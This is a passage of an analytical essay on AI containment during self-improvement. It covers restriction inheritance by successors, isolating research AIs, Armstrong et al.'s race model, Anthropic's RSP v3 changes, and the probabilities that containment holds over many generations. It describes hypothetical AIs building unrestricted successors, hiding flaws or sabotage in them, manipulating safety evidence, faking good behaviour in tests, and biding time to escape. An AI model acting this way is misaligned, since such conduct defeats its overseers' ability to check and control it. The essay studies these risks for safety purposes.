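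Testing can also fall behind model development. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help someone make biological weapons. The results of such trials remain ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

One could object that developers control how fast they build both containers and models. If a new container takes 18 months to build and a new model takes six, a developer can wait a year before training the model, so that both are ready at the same time. Containers fall behind only if the developer won't wait, or if a hard takeoff leaves no time to decide whether to wait.

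### 3. A restriction has to pass from each AI to its successor

An AI can obey a rule and still build a successor that doesn't have it. Suppose designers ask an AI to cure a disease and forbid it to use more than 1,000 computers. The rule allows the AI to use 300 of them to design a better AI, and it does. The successor has no such rule and uses a million computers.

An AI has a reason to pass on its goals to its successor, but not necessarily its restrictions. If it wants to cure a disease, a successor with the same goal will help. A limit on the computers it may use only slows that work down. An AI that merely complies with the limit has no reason to pass it on, just as someone can keep a promise never to gamble without caring whether other people do. To have a reason, it would have to want every AI to stay within the limit.

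Turchin reports an example from Armstrong. Designers could hide a string of numbers that gives an AI its maximum reward. If the AI escaped and found the string, it would be satisfied and stop. Armstrong objected that the AI might create other AIs to protect it while it enjoyed the reward. Those AIs would still be running after the original had stopped.

A restriction can also disappear without any AI trying to remove it. Suppose an AI produces 100 candidate successors, and five of them have lost the restriction by accident. If those five score highest because the restriction no longer limits them, a developer who selects on score alone will choose one of them.

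Designers could forbid the AI to build anything that lacks the rule, and require the same of everything it builds. They would then have to define what counts as a successor, a difficulty that impact penalties also face, and the AI would need a reliable way to check that its successor had the rule. A related danger is that an AI might manipulate how people train its successors and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this danger as most relevant in the near term to AIs that AI companies use heavily in their own work.

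Whether a successor inherits its predecessor's restrictions matters much less when those restrictions are outside the AI. People can put the successor in the same sealed room, behind the same outer program, and the restriction applies again without the AI's cooperation. This is a good reason to prefer external barriers to built-in aversions during a takeoff. External barriers work as long as people decide where each successor runs and the old container is strong enough for the new AI.

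### 4. An AI doing research cannot be fully isolated

An AI that improves AI needs computers, code and data to run experiments. The code is the hardest of these to make safe. Confinement normally tries to block dangerous channels and leave useful ones open, but here changing the software that will produce the AI's successor is both dangerous and the AI's authorised work. Turchin thinks a very effectively isolated AI might be useful only for abstract mathematics. Even "read-only" access to the internet hardly exists, because a computer has to send commands to a website to read it.

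An AI can have computers and data without being connected to the outside world. Developers can give it a separate research cluster and, as Turchin suggests, an old, static copy of the internet. They can let it propose changes to the training code without letting it install them.

If some connection is unavoidable, the AI's size may help contain it. At one gigabit per second, a petabyte takes about three months to copy, while ten gigabytes take 80 seconds. A developer could limit the outgoing connection so that copying even a fairly small model would take weeks, giving people time to notice. But such limits don't show whether a proposed change to the code is safe, and developers can isolate a research AI from the internet much more easily than from its successors.

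### 5. Competing developers loosen restrictions that cost them speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can make developers careless. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

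A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also causes a disaster slightly more often in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

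s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the probability to 80 percent.

If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

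s = Δ / e

A leader that chose a higher safety level would give its rival a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* at 1, the leader's AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

The table applies the model's formulas with µ at 2, which makes differences in capability more important and the race less dangerous.

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster: 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
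|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Only their own | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

In this model, more enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding more teams usually does. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. By this reasoning, Anthropic may have made the race slightly safer by redacting METR's evidence to keep it from competitors. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

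The model relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, which fits a hard takeoff better than a soft one, and that every precaution slows a team down, although some containment causes little delay. The teams in the model know exactly how dangerous their choices are, whereas real developers disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic may take the most risk. The teams also can't make agreements, and no government can impose rules. The model is therefore more useful for showing which changes would make a race safer than for predicting how dangerous a real one is.

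Users can put similar pressure on developers. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that trading programs act within fractions of a second, and that the operators of some missile defences have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Traders and armies have a reason to stop waiting for human approval once their opponents have stopped. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite James Miller, who says that a dying person who cared mainly about their own survival might rationally release a dangerous AI for a small chance of a cure.

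### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is an example of competition weakening a restriction. Since 2023, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that commitment. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

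Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that it might make the world less safe. In its policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

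The company also says that its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that governments moved slowly. It says a single company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements, and cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is if it has, or is about to have, an AI that could replace or dramatically accelerate top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is if all the competitors with such an AI have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The first promise is close to the equilibrium in the race model, where a leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

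In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Its signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic does now promise less, but the change was public, so "quietly" is hard to defend.

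Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors had no equivalent ones. The policy also gave the company a reason to deny reaching a threshold. They prefer honesty about these limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse. A pause would also have been a much clearer warning to the public than a report that the risks were high.

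Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so competition had loosened only its promise about future ones. The company has also slowed down a little since then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

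After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes "speed limits" for every frontier developer, perhaps starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days. A rule that applied to everyone would remove much of the competitive reason to skip the wait.

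Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days over six generations, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do. A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up, since 14 days adds about 4 percent to a generation that takes a year but doubles the length of one that takes two weeks. Even so, the delays Anthropic has accepted on its own last only weeks. Companies still accept some restrictions that slow them down, but competition seems to keep those restrictions small.

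### 6. A single failure may be irreversible

An escaped AI would become stronger as it gained resources, Turchin notes, whereas radioactive contamination weakens with distance and time. Developers normally improve a safety system by studying its failures, but they can't do that if the first serious failure leaves the AI in control.

An AI might cause permanent damage without leaving its computer, for example by hiding a flaw in its successor. In its policy, Anthropic asks developers to show that their AIs won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the chance of a later catastrophe. Anthropic adds that such sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed.

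One objection is that better detection could make many failures reversible. People recovered from the incidents of 2026, although they took weeks or months to notice some of them. Turchin compares containment with flying, where pilots typically make several mistakes an hour but accidents happen only about once in a million flights, because other people and systems catch the mistakes. Similarly, an escape would lead to a takeover only if the AI also avoided detection, found enough computing power and overcame the people trying to stop it. This is reassuring for weak AIs, but a superintelligence might need only one opportunity to take over.

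### Ten generations in a row

Containment has to hold in every generation. If it holds with probability 0.95 in each of ten generations, and the generations are independent, it holds throughout with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To raise that to 0.90, the developer would have to cut the chance of failure in each generation from 5 percent to about 1 percent, because 0.90^(1/10) is about 0.99.

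The chance of failure probably won't stay the same, however. The figures in the table are invented.

| Chance of failure in each generation | Probability that containment holds for all ten |
|---|---|
| Always 5 percent | 0.60 |
| Always 1 percent | 0.90 |
| 5 percent at first, then half as much each time | 0.90 |
| 1 percent at first, then one and a half times as much each time | 0.27 |

The container that starts with a 1 percent chance of failure does much worse in the end than the one that starts at 5 percent and keeps improving. A developer who tested only the first generation would choose the wrong one. Whether barriers can keep up with AIs is disputed, and it therefore matters more than how good the first barriers are.

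Failures in different generations also won't be independent. If a single flaw, present from the start, accounts for most of the 5 percent failure rate per generation, the probability of getting through all ten generations is closer to 0.95 than to 0.60. Because shared causes make failures happen together, they make a long series of generations safer for a given failure rate, but they also make several layers of protection less safe than they look.

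These figures also include failures that people could survive. If only one failure in ten is irreversible, a 5 percent chance of failure per generation means a 0.5 percent chance of an irreversible one. The chance of avoiding irreversible failure for ten generations is then about 95 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, or how many generations a takeoff would have.

### Containment for a limited time

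Supporters of containment need to show only that it can hold until people can check the AI's goals or decide to stop, not that it can last through a whole takeoff. If that takes three generations instead of ten, and containment has a 0.95 probability of holding in each, the probability that it holds throughout is about 0.86 instead of 0.60.

People might not have to let AIs become superintelligent. Turchin suggests keeping AI at a safe level of capability, much as a nuclear power station keeps its chain reaction steady. The AI might be about as capable as ten people working together, which is useful but still manageable. Turchin calls this figure an intuitive bet, and estimates that an AI equal to more than 1,000 people could break most of the defences he proposes.

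Contained AIs can also help build better containers. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Omohundro's proposal for "safe-AI scaffolding", in which highly constrained AIs develop methods of formal verification and help design more intelligent AIs that are still safe. People could use each generation of AIs to look for flaws in the next container before using it. They wouldn't have to trust the AIs' claims, because they could test any reported flaw and check proofs with a simple program. This is the best answer to the claim that barriers improve too slowly, because work on the barriers speeds up as the AIs improve.

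In a soft takeoff, developers would have time to learn from failures while the AIs were still weak. Planes and power stations became safer in much the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their testing after the incidents of 2026, which is some evidence that AI developers already learn from failures.

Developers might also catch an AI just as it turns against them. Turchin argues that an AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision should be visible for a moment. A monitor could shut the AI down at that point. But the moment might last only a millisecond, and the monitor would have to read the AI's thoughts, which monitors can't do well with most neural networks.

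How much all this helps depends on whether people can check an AI's goals. An AI that recognises a test may fake good behaviour. Babcock and colleagues warn that testing itself may be dangerous, and the only way to find out whether it is may be to run more tests. Anthropic warns in its policy that AIs may come to do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments. Assessors would then have to consider whether AIs had manipulated the evidence.

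There may also be too little time for safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AIs sped up the research. If so, containment that held for one year would help little unless developers then stopped and used the AIs they already had to continue the safety research. Temporary containment is therefore a good plan only for developers who are willing to stop if the checks fail.

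### Using an AI only a few times

Turchin proposes limiting the number of times anyone uses a very capable AI. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the probability of completing 1,000 uses without such an error is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. For 10,000 uses, it falls to about 37 percent. A few hundred answers might be enough to solve some of the world's hardest problems, so people could get much of the benefit and then switch the AI off.

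People using a confined AI could get more from each use by asking for tools instead of answers. In Turchin's example, they use the powerful AI once, to write a program for a narrow AI that searches for life-extending drugs. They can then run the narrow AI as often as they like. This replaces many risky uses with one, but someone has to check a long and perhaps unfamiliar program for anything harmful.

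Limited use also makes imperfect barriers more valuable. Turchin calculates that if each of about 30 independent measures fails 90 percent of the time, they all fail together about 4 percent of the time. That figure is much too low if a sufficiently capable AI could defeat them all, and Turchin doesn't expect the measures to contain a superintelligence.

The calculation also treats errors as random. An AI that wanted to escape could behave well 999 times and wait for the question that gave it the best opportunity. Rationing helps against such an AI only by limiting its opportunities and what it learns about its keepers.

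Self-improvement is hard to ration because research takes many attempts. If each use of the AI carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, at least one disaster would be almost certain over 141,006 uses, the number of test runs that Anthropic searched. Turchin accepts that if millions of AIs run for many years, any containment system will eventually fail.

### Supplement or first line of defence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats measures that limit an AI's abilities as temporary and supplementary, and argues that in the long run safety has to come from the AI's goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy call confinement "a first line of defense", but they mean in the early stages, when a project might build a general AI unexpectedly, without having invested in security. The AI might still be limited enough then for a simple container to hold it. They therefore recommend developing cheap, easy-to-use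 confinement software, so that even unprepared teams will have it.

Both views can be right, because containment can come first without being the main source of safety. It is most useful for early AIs, whose goals people understand least and whose abilities are still modest. As AIs improve, safety has to depend more on the goals developers have given them. If developers haven't learned to give AIs safe goals before the barriers fail, containment will only have postponed the problem.

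Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that easy confinement could create "a false sense of security". A team might think it had done its duty by running an elementary confinement program. Turchin makes a similar point about helmets, which may encourage riders to go faster. If a container halves the chance that each dangerous experiment ends in an escape, but the team feels safe enough to run three times as many experiments, an escape becomes about 50 percent more likely overall, provided the chance per experiment is small.
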